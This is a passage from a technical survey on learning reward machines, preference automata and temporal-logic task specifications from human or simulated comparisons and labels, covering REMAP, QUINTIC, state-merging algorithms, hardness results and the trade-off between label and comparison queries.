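REMAP needs the teacher's answers to be perfectly consistent. Suppose that in the second round of key-then-door, the teacher compares "kd" with ε and mistakenly calls them equal. Unification merges their variables, so ε takes the value 1 from the counterexample. The teacher then correctly ranks "kdk" above ε, which requires an output greater than 1. No available output is greater than 1, so the solver finds no solution, and REMAP has no procedure for identifying the wrong answer. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

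A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model would almost certainly make such a mistake. In the version of the run that compares every string with ε, nine of the 16 comparisons involve a string that is worth 1. Even if the judge recognises every tie, it gets each of these nine right with probability 0.731, and all of them with probability 0.06. Asking each question several times would help if the errors are independent, and the number of repetitions needed depends on how noisy the judge is.

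Repeating a question doesn't help if the teacher keeps making the same mistake. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, used a language model as the teacher for membership queries. In one test, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 30 times whether each of various binary numbers was divisible by three. For several numbers it was wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote over more answers would be more likely to give the wrong answer.

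Their algorithm tolerates such errors by comparing whole rows. If each stored answer is wrong with probability η, the rows of two prefixes that lead to the same state should differ in a fraction 2η(1 − η) of their cells, which is 18% when η is 0.1. The learner treats two prefixes as leading to different states only if their rows differ by clearly more than this. The same idea might work for comparisons, but Chen and colleagues apply it only to labels, and their proof of convergence assumes perfect answers to equivalence queries.

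The teacher must also be able to say "equal". If it had to choose a winner every time, no two variables would merge, and the four strings in the first table would seem to need four different outputs. Many studies let people declare a tie, but human ties are not always exact. A person who can't see small differences may call A equal to B and B equal to C, and unification would then merge all three, even if the person prefers A to C.

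The learner also has to be given the possible outputs in advance. If a judge thinks picking up the key is already worth something, the judge will prefer "kd" to "k" and "k" to ε. These answers are consistent, but no assignment of 0 and 1 satisfies them.

### Where the numbers come from

Every counterexample in REMAP's main analysis comes with its true value. Hsiung and colleagues call this strong feedback and mention weaker kinds, such as saying only that the machine's value is wrong. They also define a looser equivalence, under which a machine only has to rank all sequences correctly, but their proofs and experiments use exact values.

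The method is therefore less purely comparative than its name suggests. A teacher who can state the value of a counterexample could presumably state the value of any other sequence, and L* could then learn the reward machine with 17 membership queries. The argument for REMAP is that people find comparisons easier and that it needs very few absolute judgements. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP needs at most four values for key-then-door, and the run above used one.

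This advantage disappears with sampling, because someone has to check the machine's value for every sampled sequence. Checking whether a sequence is worth 0 takes the same judgement as a membership query. In the run above, the second equivalence query would need 88 such checks, five times the number of membership queries in the whole L* run. People would then spend most of their time giving absolute scores, which the comparisons were meant to spare them.

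A learner could also mix the two types of question, as Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*.

### Final output and summed reward

REMAP's teacher prefers whichever sequence ends with the higher output from the reward machine, while a Bradley-Terry judge compares the sequences' returns. Whether the two agree depends on what the machine's outputs represent.

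In the run above, the output was the value of the trajectory so far. The output after the last step is then the return, and the two ways of comparing are the same. In their experiments, however, Hsiung and colleagues use the reward for the latest step as the output, and the two kinds of judge then disagree:

| Trajectory | Reward at each step | Final output | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| kd | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
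| kdo | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who compares returns is indifferent between "kd" and "kdo" and prefers both to "o". Someone who compares final outputs prefers "kd" to "kdo" and is indifferent between "kdo" and "o". To give the answers REMAP expects in those experiments, a person would have to watch two whole clips and say which one earned more reward in its last step, which is a strange question and quite different from asking which clip is better.

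Final outputs are a natural choice when people judge the states themselves. For example, Hsiung and colleagues suggest classifying vehicle manoeuvres as safe, risky, dangerous or fatal, with each label attached to the machine's state after the manoeuvre.

If people do compare whole trajectories, the learner can still use REMAP to find the three-state machine with outputs 0, 0 and 1, but it must then set the reward for each step to the change in output, so that "kdo" earns 0, 1 and 0. The usual conversion from a Moore machine to a reward machine puts each state's output on the transitions that lead into it. This would give the agent another reward of 1 for every step it takes after finishing the task.

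This approach requires a small number of possible returns. In Early and colleagues' 100-step Key task, a machine that outputs the return so far needs at least one state for each possible return, or about 100 states. A machine that outputs the reward for the latest step needs only three: without the key, holding the key outside the treasure zone, and holding the key inside it. To learn the smaller machine, the learner has to infer the rewards of single steps from comparisons of returns, which are sums of those rewards.

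### Learning from comparisons of sums

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends REMAP to do this. Its algorithm, QUINTIC, learns quantitative automata, which combine a finite-state machine with a rule for turning the machine's sequence of outputs into one number. The rule can take the sum, discounted sum or product of the outputs, or just the final output, as REMAP does. A product suits probabilities, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the sequence. The teacher compares the resulting numbers, and the learner knows which rule the teacher uses.

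For a sum, the reward for the last step is the value of the whole sequence minus the value of the sequence without that step. To build its table, the learner has to determine whether two such rewards are equal. Let one sequence consist of s followed by the step a, and the other of s′ followed by b. If V is the value of a sequence, the two last rewards are

V(sa) − V(s) and V(s′b) − V(s′).

Comparing sa with s′b, and s with s′, can help show whether a's reward is higher than b's. If sa is better than s′b but s is no better than s′, then a's reward must be higher. If both comparisons come out equal, the two rewards are equal. But if sa is better than s′b and s is also better than s′, a's reward may be higher than b's, lower or the same.

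The second pair compares each sequence with its own shorter version, which shows whether each last reward is positive, zero or negative. If the signs differ, the larger reward is clear, and if both rewards are zero, they are equal. If both are positive or both are negative, the comparisons don't determine whether the rewards are equal or which is larger.

Suppose the agent gets a reward every time it visits the door after getting the key, and the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 5. The teacher ranks "kdd" above "kd" and "kd" above "k", so both visits gave a positive reward. But the ranking would be the same whether the rewards were 1 and 1, or 1 and 5. More comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because a machine that alternates between rewards of 1 and 5 produces the same ranking of all strings as one that always gives 1. In both cases, the string with more door visits after the key ranks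 higher.

QUINTIC therefore has to guess. It uses a solver to find values that satisfy all the constraints and make as many of the undecided pairs equal as possible, since more equal cells tend to mean fewer states. It then unifies the table, expands it if necessary, and continues until it has a machine to submit. If the teacher's counterexamples rule out that machine, QUINTIC tries another guess. In the example, the simplest guess is that every visit gives the same reward. If that were wrong, a counterexample would eventually reveal it, so information about the reward values again comes from the equivalence queries.

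A wrong series of guesses could go on forever, with a larger table each time. QUINTIC therefore tries all series up to a certain length before allowing longer ones. Hsiung and colleagues prove that this search misses no machine and ends with a minimal one.

Discounting makes the problem harder because it scales the last rewards of two sequences differently when the sequences have different lengths. The first pair of comparisons then no longer helps, and only the signs of those rewards can still be used.

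In the experiments, QUINTIC learned all 25 target machines under each of the four rules, again from a simulated teacher. Each configuration ran 100 times per target. Its average number of preference queries was never lower than REMAP's, and it usually collected many more inequalities because wrong guesses enlarge the table. Some discounted targets involved at least 1,000 undecided relations at once, but QUINTIC typically made no more than 50 guesses in total before it found the answer. Solving for the guesses was sometimes very slow, especially for products, which require a kind of arithmetic that takes more computation.

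Without the limit on the length of a series, QUINTIC never finished on some targets with products, though it learned every target under the other three rules. When it did not add counterexamples to its table, it ran out of memory on some targets. Telling the learner a counterexample's true value, rather than only that the learner's value was wrong, did not consistently reduce the number of guesses, but it tended to reduce the solver's running time.

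QUINTIC removes the mismatch between final outputs and returns, so it is a better fit than REMAP for preferences over whole trajectories. It keeps REMAP's other assumptions about the teacher, including exact ties and perfect consistency. It also requires people to compare a trajectory with its own beginning, which may be harder than comparing two clips of the same length.

### Human teachers

No published experiment appears to have used REMAP or QUINTIC with human teachers, and newer work hasn't tested related methods with them either. In *PALS*, Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues extend L* to learn game policies from a source of preferences that the algorithm itself revises as it makes more queries, and they test it on benchmark games.

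Membership queries can be hard for people to answer. In the early 1990s, an attempt to use them to train a recogniser of handwritten digits failed because the algorithm generated blurred images halfway between two digits, which people couldn't classify reliably. REMAP can produce equally odd queries because it joins prefixes and suffixes without regard to the environment. A query may include "kddd" even if the agent can't stay at the door, or "kd" when the key and the door are ten steps apart. Nobody could film such a trajectory, so a person would have to judge a written description instead.

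People also need a way to decline a question. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) lets the teacher answer that it doesn't know whether a sequence is acceptable. The teacher can then say that if one sequence is acceptable, so is another. When sequences are only acceptable or unacceptable, this means the second is at least as good as the first, which is a comparison.

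Hsiung and colleagues point out that preferences needn't come from individuals. A program could use footage of many drivers avoiding debris on a road to rank each response by how often drivers chose it. Such a ranking can't contradict itself, because it compares numbers. But two responses would rarely be equally common, so someone would have to decide which differences are small enough to treat as ties.

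The equivalence query is probably the largest obstacle. For self-driving cars, Chen and colleagues imagine a language model judging example trajectories while a simulator looks for counterexamples to the proposed machine. However, the simulator can recognise a counterexample only if it can already tell good driving from bad. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, remove equivalence queries because they don't expect non-experts to be able to tell whether a formal description matches what they want. Their learner can also restrict its questions to sequences that are possible in the environment. Their teacher is simulated too, and it labels single sequences instead of comparing them.

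## Learning an automaton from a fixed set of comparisons

REMAP and QUINTIC need a teacher who is available throughout learning. Often there is only a dataset of comparisons collected earlier, and if none of them includes "kod", the learner cannot ask for one that does. Rahmani and Fu (2025) study this case in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their algorithm learns a finite-state machine that ranks sequences, and it allows for pairs that a person cannot rank.

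### Preference automata

A preference automaton is a finite-state machine in which every state has a rank, together with a partial order on the ranks. To compare two sequences, we run both through the machine and look up the ranks of the states where they end. If the ranks are the same, the person is indifferent. If one rank is higher, the person prefers the sequence that has it. If the ranks are different but the order places neither above the other, the sequences are incomparable.

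Key-then-door needs its usual three states. "No key" and "key held" share the low rank, and "done" has the high one.

Rahmani and Fu's main example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The garden's owner distinguishes four outcomes:

- **A:** tulips first, then at least one other type of flower.
- **B:** two types of flower, starting with daisies or orchids.
- **C:** only tulips.
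- **D:** no flowers, only daisies or only orchids.

Rank A is the best and D the worst, while B and C are incomparable. The automaton has six states because histories with the same rank can lead to different ranks later. For example, "nothing yet" and "only daisies" both have rank D, but pollinating tulips next leads to rank C from the first and rank B from the second.

### Incomparable outcomes

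An earlier paper on the same garden, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), gives two reasons why people may be unable to rank outcomes. They may lack the time or information to decide, or the outcomes may have no common basis for comparison. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces this to the completeness axiom of utility theory, which requires that a person can compare any two options, and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned the axiom.

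A single number per outcome must put B above C, below it or level with it. Putting them level may look harmless, say with A worth 2, B and C worth 1, and D worth 0. The trouble starts when the robot can't be sure of the outcome. Rahmani and colleagues added rain, a bird that forces the robot to hide, and a battery that lasts 12 steps. These are the outcome probabilities for two of the policies they computed:

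| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.110 | 0.689 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| Second | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |

With the values above, the second policy is better, at 1.23 against 1.09. If B is worth 1.5 instead of 1, the first policy is better, at 1.43 against 1.24. Both sets of values agree with every preference the owner expressed, so whoever chooses the values decides which policy is better.

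Giving each outcome two numbers avoids this. Suppose A is (3, 3), B is (2, 1), C is (1, 2) and D is (0, 0), and one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as high on both numbers and higher on at least one. Then B and C are incomparable, as required. Any partial order on finitely many outcomes can be represented this way, though it may need more than two numbers per outcome.

For planning, Rahmani and colleagues turn the partial order into several objectives. In one version, these are the probability of A, the probability of A or B, and the probability of A or C. The first policy scores 0.110, 0.799 and 0.291, and the second scores 0.239, 0.250 and 0.980. Neither policy is at least as good as the other on all three, so the partial order doesn't rank them. Someone still has to choose between them explicitly, for example by giving each objective a weight.

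### Why finding the smallest automaton is hard

As when learning from observed rewards, a learner can avoid memorising the data by looking for the smallest automaton that fits it. This search is hard in both settings. For comparisons, Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set.

Checking a proposed automaton is easy, since a program only has to run every word through it and compare the ranks. To show that finding one is hard, they start from an older problem. Given some strings to accept and some to reject, is there an ordinary automaton with at most k states that classifies them all correctly? Gold and Angluin proved in 1978 that this is NP-hard. (*Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) supplies a proof for alphabets of two symbols, which Gold's results did not directly cover.)

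Any instance of the older problem becomes a set of comparisons in which all accepted strings are tied with each other, all rejected strings are tied with each other, and every accepted string is preferred to every rejected one. If an ordinary automaton classifies the strings correctly, ranking its accepting states above the others gives a preference automaton of the same size. Conversely, a preference automaton that fits these comparisons must give all the accepted strings one rank and all the rejected strings a lower one. Making the states with the higher rank accepting and all others rejecting gives an ordinary automaton of the same size. A fast algorithm for learning from comparisons would therefore solve the older problem quickly too. None of these comparisons involves an incomparable pair, so the difficulty doesn't come from the partial order.

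Finding a machine close to the smallest size is also hard in the worst case. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) proved in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* that for ordinary automata, getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any constant ε > 0, where n is the total length of the strings. Memorising the strings achieves a factor of about n. The translation into comparisons preserves the number of states, so the same limit applies to preference automata.

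*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete even with richer data that give the machine's output after every step of a single run, with only two possible inputs and two possible outputs.

These results concern the least helpful datasets. REMAP avoids such datasets by choosing its own comparisons. Rahmani and Fu instead give a fast algorithm that succeeds if the fixed dataset contains the comparisons it needs.

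### Merging states

Their algorithm extends RPNI, a standard method from 1992 for learning automata from accepted and rejected strings. It works in three stages:

1. Group the words that ties connect, directly or through other words. Each group becomes a rank, and the strict preferences order the ranks.
2. Build a prefix tree, which has one state for each word and each beginning of a word. States for words in the dataset have their group's rank, and the others have none.
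3. Take the states in order, shorter words first and then alphabetically, and try to merge each with the earlier ones. If a merged state now has two successors for the same symbol, merge those as well, and so on. If this would join two different ranks, undo the merge and try the next candidate.

Consider a key-then-door dataset of 14 words. Eight have the low rank: the empty word ε, "d", "k", "o", "dd", "kk", "ko" and "od". Six have the high rank: "kd", "kdd", "kdk", "kdo", "kkd" and "kod". Seven ties are enough to connect the low words and five to connect the high ones. With one strict preference, for "kd" over "d", that makes 13 comparisons. The prefix tree has 14 states, and merging proceeds as follows:

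- "d" merges with ε. Going to the door from the merged state now leads both to itself and to "dd", so "dd" joins it.
- "k" can't merge with ε. The next d would lead to "kd", which has the high rank, and also back to the merged group, which has the low one.
- "o" merges with ε, and "od" follows.
- "kd" has a different rank from every earlier state, so it stays separate.
- "kk" can't merge with ε, because "kkd" has the high rank, but it can merge with "k". The same goes for "ko".
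- "kdd", "kdk" and "kdo" merge with "kd".

The three remaining states are "no key", "key held" and "done", and the transitions between them are correct. In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the total word length and the cube of the number of comparisons.

### Characteristic samples

Suppose the dataset lacks "kod". When the algorithm reaches "ko", it first tries merging it with ε. Both have the low rank, and no remaining word that extends "ko" rules out the merge, so the algorithm accepts it. In the resulting machine, any other step after picking up the key leads back to "no key", and "kod" gets the low rank. This machine fits all 12 remaining comparisons and has the right number of states, but if the agent has to walk from the key to the door, no trajectory can reach the high rank.

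A characteristic sample is a dataset that rules out such mistakes. Rahmani and Fu require four things of it, all defined by reference to the smallest automaton that represents the person's true preferences:

- The words, or their beginnings, use every transition.
- Take the shortest word that reaches a state, and extend any such word by at most one symbol. Whenever one of the original words and one of the extended words lead to different states, the dataset must contain a continuation that gives them different ranks.
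- Every state has some word that ends there.
- The comparisons imply the correct relation between every two words. Incomparable words must have no chain of ties or preferences that orders them.

If the dataset meets these conditions, the algorithm is guaranteed to recover the true automaton in its smallest form. The 14-word dataset meets them all, but without "kod" it would fail the second, because nothing would distinguish ε from "ko".

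Characteristic samples can be small. For the related problem in which the data include the output after every step, Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) show in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* that (states × symbols + 1) × (states + 1) traces are enough to form one. That is 40 traces for key-then-door and 133 for the garden. In practice, though, nobody can check whether a sample is characteristic without already knowing the true automaton.

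In Giantamidis and Tripakis's setting, a characteristic sample stays characteristic when more traces are added, but adding comparisons can stop a sample from being characteristic. Suppose someone adds "ddd" to the 14-word dataset and correctly judges that "kd" is better. No tie connects "ddd" to the other low words, so the algorithm gives "ddd" its own rank. The algorithm can then no longer merge "d" with ε, and the machine grows from three states to six.

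### Results on the garden

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on the garden automaton. They generated random words with an average of three symbols, compared each word with a third or a half of the others, and used the true automaton to determine the result of each comparison. They built ten datasets of each size. The table shows how many were characteristic and how many led to exactly the right automaton.

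| Words | Characteristic (a third) | Correct (a third) | Characteristic (half) | Correct (half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm sometimes succeeded without a characteristic sample, but mostly on the smaller datasets. Among datasets with 300 or more words, when each word was compared with a third of the others, every dataset that was not characteristic failed only the fourth condition. Outcome C is a likely cause. Only words made up entirely of tulips belong to it, so even a large dataset contains few of them, and random comparisons may not connect them through ties.

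Random pairs are also an inefficient way to gather this information. Comparing each of 200 words with half of the others takes at least about 10,000 comparisons. Someone who already knew the ranks could convey the same relations with 200 comparisons, 196 of them ties.

The table counts only exact recovery. A machine with one wrong transition may still rank most pairs correctly, and the experiment doesn't measure how often this happened.

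### Missing ties and wrong answers

The algorithm depends heavily on ties, which many datasets don't have. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that the preference data used to align AI systems are generally collected by forcing people to choose one of two options. Without ties, the algorithm fails for the same reason as REMAP and would return the prefix tree of the 14-word dataset unchanged.

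A wrong tie does the opposite. If someone mistakenly calls "d" and "kkd" equal, that one answer joins the low and high groups. All 14 words then have the same rank, every merge succeeds, and the result is a single state that treats all trajectories as equally good. The preference for "kd" over "d" contradicts the ties, but the algorithm does not detect this. Rahmani and Fu assume that a preference automaton generates the comparisons without errors.

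Methods for related problems suggest some repairs:

- *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes an extension to a software library for learning automata, sketches a more tolerant merging rule for labelled data. Given an estimate of the error rate, it calculates how likely random errors are to produce at least as many mismatches as a merge would create. A merge that is too unlikely can then be rejected.
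- When an answer contradicts earlier ones, the algorithm of Shah and colleagues finds which of its assumptions are responsible. It needed more queries as the error rate rose, and a fixed dataset can't supply them.
- For noisy rewards, a baseline method in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* replays a trajectory until it has enough samples to estimate the average rewards. This too requires new data.

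### Comparison with a neural reward model

A recurrent reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can use the same dataset. It is less sensitive to errors, because a wrong answer adds one term to the loss instead of joining two ranks. It doesn't need explicit ties, since roughly even splits in preference between two kinds of trajectory push their returns together. It can also take raw states as input instead of symbols. But it outputs a single return, so it can't represent incomparable outcomes.

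When the data are clean and sufficient, the automaton's advantage is that its rule holds for sequences of any length. The closest evidence comes from labelled strings. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) trained RPNI and two kinds of recurrent network on the same data. The networks had higher average accuracy than RPNI on only 9 of 36 test sets. LSTMs generally did worse on languages that forbid one symbol from following another at any distance than on languages that forbid certain adjacent symbols. Key-then-door resembles the harder kind, because a string is worth 0 exactly when no d follows a k at any distance. These were older networks, but *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) found that recurrent networks, including LSTMs, often outperform transformers at recognising such languages.

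Switching to a network doesn't avoid the worst-case difficulty. Chalermsook and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Valiant that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every finite automaton from random examples, even if it may output something other than an automaton.

Some methods fall between the two. *DeepDFA* (2024) learns an automaton through a probabilistic relaxation, so it can be trained like a neural network. With 1% of labels wrong, it did better than the best recurrent network on most configurations of random automata. One could also learn an automaton from a small, carefully checked set of comparisons and then give its state to a neural reward model as an extra input, as Alinejad and colleagues do with an automaton they already have. The network would then only have to learn the size of the rewards, and could do so from the larger, noisier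 dataset.

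## Learning temporal-logic objectives from labels and comparisons

A temporal-logic formula can express in one line what an automaton represents as a table of states and transitions, and people may find the formula easier to check. Learning formulas also changes the measure of simplicity, because the learner searches for the shortest formula instead of the automaton with the fewest states.

### Formulas and their automata

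Linear temporal logic on finite traces describes sequences of steps. A trace lists which propositions are true at each step of a trajectory, so the strings of k, d and o used so far are traces. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), the logic has four main operators:

- **X p** (next): there is a next step, and p holds there.
- **F p** (eventually): p holds now or at some later step.
- **G p** (always): p holds now and at every later step.
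- **p U q** (until): q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

Key-then-door is F(k ∧ X F d), which means that the agent picks up the key at some step and is at the door at some later step. If k and d can't occur in the same step, for example because every step has a single symbol, the X can be dropped to give F(k ∧ F d).

We can turn the formula into an automaton by reading a trace one step at a time and, after each step, rewriting the formula as the condition the rest of the trace must meet.

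| Condition before the step | Step is k | Step is d | Step is o |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(k ∧ X F d) | F d | F(k ∧ X F d) | F(k ∧ X F d) |
| F d | F d | true | F d |
| true | true | true | true |

After the first k, the rest of the trace must contain a door or satisfy the original formula. Any trace that satisfies the original formula contains a door, so this condition simplifies to F d. A trace is good if the condition is "true" when the trace ends. The three conditions, which are the original formula, F d and "true", correspond to the states "no key", "key held" and "done". Giving a reward of 1 for reaching "true" produces the reward machine from earlier.

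Every formula has such an automaton, although in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Some automata have no equivalent formula in this logic, such as the two-state automaton that checks whether the agent has picked up an even number of keys. Tasks that never end need a different kind of automaton. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses Rabin automata, which accept or reject an infinite trajectory according to which of the automaton's states it visits infinitely often.

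### Learning a formula from good and bad traces

Suppose a teacher labels the traces "kdo" and "okd" as good, and "dko" and "odk" as bad. At least three formulas fit these labels, but they classify other traces differently.

| Formula | Meaning | Size | "k" | "kod" | "dkd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬d U k | get the key, with no visit to the door before it | 3 | good | good | bad |
| F(k ∧ X d) | go to the door immediately after getting the key | 5 | bad | bad | good |
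| F(k ∧ F d) | go to the door at any time after getting the key | 5 | bad | good | good |

A formula's size is the number of operators and propositions in it, counting ¬d as one. No formula of size 1 or 2 fits the four labels, and ¬d U k is the only one of size 3 that does. A learner that prefers short formulas therefore chooses it, and an agent trained on it can pick up the key and stop. If the teacher labels "k" as bad, ¬d U k no longer fits, but the other two formulas still do and are the same size as each other. A label for "kod" would rule out one of them.

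An exact learner can find the shortest formula with a SAT solver, much as Xu and colleagues find the smallest reward machine. For each formula size, the learner creates variables that encode which operator or proposition is at each node, how the nodes connect, and whether each part of the formula holds at each position of each trace. Even the small example above needs 36 variables of the last kind for formulas of size 3.

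This search quickly becomes slow. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) note in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* that finding the shortest formula is NP-hard even for very small fragments of the logic, and that the number of formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each extra node. Their program doesn't guarantee the shortest formula. It lists "directed" formulas, which fix the order of events, and combines them with "and" and "or".

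In their example, a robot must visit an office before a rubbish container and never enter a wet area. The program separately finds a directed formula for the first condition and another simple formula, "never wet", for the second, then joins them. The method handles formulas about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and it usually returns some formula even if it runs out of time. But restricting the language also affects which formula the learner picks. This method's language omits U, so the method could not return ¬d U k for the four traces above.

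Roy and Huang keep a list of all formulas up to a given size that fit the labels so far. Their learner takes its current best guess and another formula from the list, finds a trace on which they disagree, and queries the teacher for its label. Each label eliminates at least one of the two formulas, and often many others. Across 36 target formulas, the learner needed an average of 6.2 labels after an initial ten to identify the target, or 2.5 when it could only query traces that were possible in a given environment. Some of the lists contained millions of formulas. Building the list was also faster than using a SAT solver, taking 8.8 seconds instead of 22.4 for targets of size 7.

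The teacher in these experiments was a program that could also give hints. For a delivery robot that must drop off each object before picking up another, the hint that a delivery should follow each pickup reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16. When the learner used hints only to decide which candidates to examine first, wrong hints never stopped it from finding the target.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate instead of discarding those that conflict with a label. The candidates can come from templates with blanks, such as "first __, later __". If the three formulas in the table are the only candidates and each extra node halves a formula's initial probability, ¬d U k starts at 0.67 and the others at 0.17 each. If the teacher mislabels 10% of traces and labels "k" as bad, these probabilities become 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. A mistaken label can therefore lower the correct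 formula's probability, but later labels can raise it again.

Demonstrations are harder to learn from because they contain only good traces, so a formula that accepts everything fits them perfectly. Kasenberg and Scheutz look for formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour does, and trade this off against keeping the formula short. They measure a violation by how many steps one would have to skip to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. For example, "dkd" violates ¬d U k, but skipping the first step fixes it.

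### Preferences that respect a formula

Shah and colleagues combine labels with comparisons. They cite evidence that people answer comparisons more accurately than requests for labels, although each comparison carries less information. To connect the two, they assume that the person's preferences are membership-respecting, meaning that an unacceptable trajectory never ranks above an acceptable one or level with it. If φ(x) is 1 when x is acceptable and 0 otherwise, then

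x ⪯ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y),

where x ⪯ y means that y is at least as good as x.

The assumption puts no other limit on how people rank trajectories. A judge may prefer "kd" to "kod" because it is quicker, and "k" to "o" because it is closer to the goal. REMAP would have had no solution for such preferences when the only possible outputs were 0 and 1.

If the judge prefers x to y, the learner can eliminate every formula that accepts y but rejects x. If the judge calls them equal, the learner can eliminate every formula that accepts only one of them. If the judge calls them incomparable, the learner gains no information.

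Of the three formulas in the table, ¬d U k accepts "k" and rejects "dkd", while the other two do the opposite. A judge who prefers "dkd" to "k" therefore rules out ¬d U k without labelling either trace. No comparison is certain to separate the other two, because F(k ∧ F d) accepts every trace that F(k ∧ X d) accepts. For example, a judge might prefer "kd" to "kod" because "kod" is unacceptable, or because it is acceptable but slow.

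### Why comparisons may not locate the line

Strict preferences can never rule out an objective that accepts everything or one that accepts nothing. They can also fail to distinguish between more realistic objectives. Suppose ten routes take 1, 2, ..., 10 minutes, and a passenger prefers shorter routes but accepts only those up to a certain length. The passenger picks the shorter route in all 45 possible comparisons, wherever that limit lies, so the comparisons leave open all 11 possibilities, from no acceptable routes to ten.

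Once the order is known, the learner can find the limit with at most four labels. It asks whether a route near the middle is acceptable, discards about half of the possibilities, and repeats. The agent needs the limit if it should refuse a trip when every route is too slow, but not if it only has to choose the best available route.

### Choosing between a label and a comparison

Shah and colleagues' learner repeatedly asks a question and removes the candidates that the answer rules out, until one remains. For automata, it searches small machines first and represents the candidates with a SAT solver. Each preference adds the constraint that if the worse trajectory ends in an accepting state, the better one must too. Because there are infinitely many automata, the learner also needs equivalence queries.

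At each round, the learner takes two remaining candidates and up to four trajectories that distinguish them. From these it selects the most useful label request and the most useful comparison, judged by how many candidates would remain in the worst case. It then has to choose between the two questions. Its measure of loss is

(cost of the question / cost of the dearer type) × (share of candidates left).

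Choosing which type of question to ask is a bandit problem, in which a learner has to discover by trial which option works best. One rule bases the choice on the worst-case loss of each question, and a second uses the average loss from earlier questions of the same type. A standard algorithm, EXP4, gradually gives more weight to the rule that has worked better. If the judge keeps answering "incomparable", for example, the second rule will start to favour labels.

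In one experiment, a simulated robot starts with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. It has to learn that after getting wet, it must dry off before recharging. A program answered the learner's questions, and about a tenth of the pairs were incomparable. As labels were assumed to take more effort, the learner replaced them with comparisons, using about two on average for each label it avoided.

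The other main experiment used monotone predicates, conditions that accept more trajectories as their parameters rise. For example, a car passenger might accept journeys that stay within a time limit and keep a minimum distance from other cars. Raising the time limit or reducing the minimum distance can only make more journeys acceptable. Across 100 random targets, each label saved required about 2.4 extra comparisons. When labels took little effort, adding comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the greedy choice of questions and to settings they had tuned for labels that take a lot of effort.

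These exchange rates suggest that comparisons are worthwhile only if a label costs more than about twice as much as a comparison. Even then, they may not save anything. The table uses their results on the Tomita languages, seven small automata often used as a benchmark, with each label costing as much as eight comparisons. The last two columns multiply the averages by these costs and omit equivalence queries, whose number was the same for both methods.

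| Language | Labels, labels only | Labels, mixed | Comparisons, mixed | Cost, labels only | Cost, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

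The mixed method used fewer labels on every language, but on languages 4 and 7 the extra comparisons cost more than the labels they replaced. The measure of loss may be partly responsible. With these query costs, a label that halves the number of candidates has a loss of 0.5, while a comparison that eliminates none has a loss of 0.125. The learner can therefore keep requesting comparisons that eliminate few or no candidates.

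Wrong answers can cause two kinds of contradiction. The preferences may form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, or the person may prefer a trajectory labelled bad to one labelled good. The learner finds the conflicting answers and either drops them all, including any correct ones, or asks the person to correct them. A wrong answer that contradicts nothing goes unnoticed unless further test questions reveal it.

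### Measuring how well a trajectory satisfies a formula

The formulas so far only separate good trajectories from bad ones. Formulas in signal temporal logic can also score trajectories. They apply the same operators to measurements such as position and speed, and can include time limits such as "within 10 seconds".

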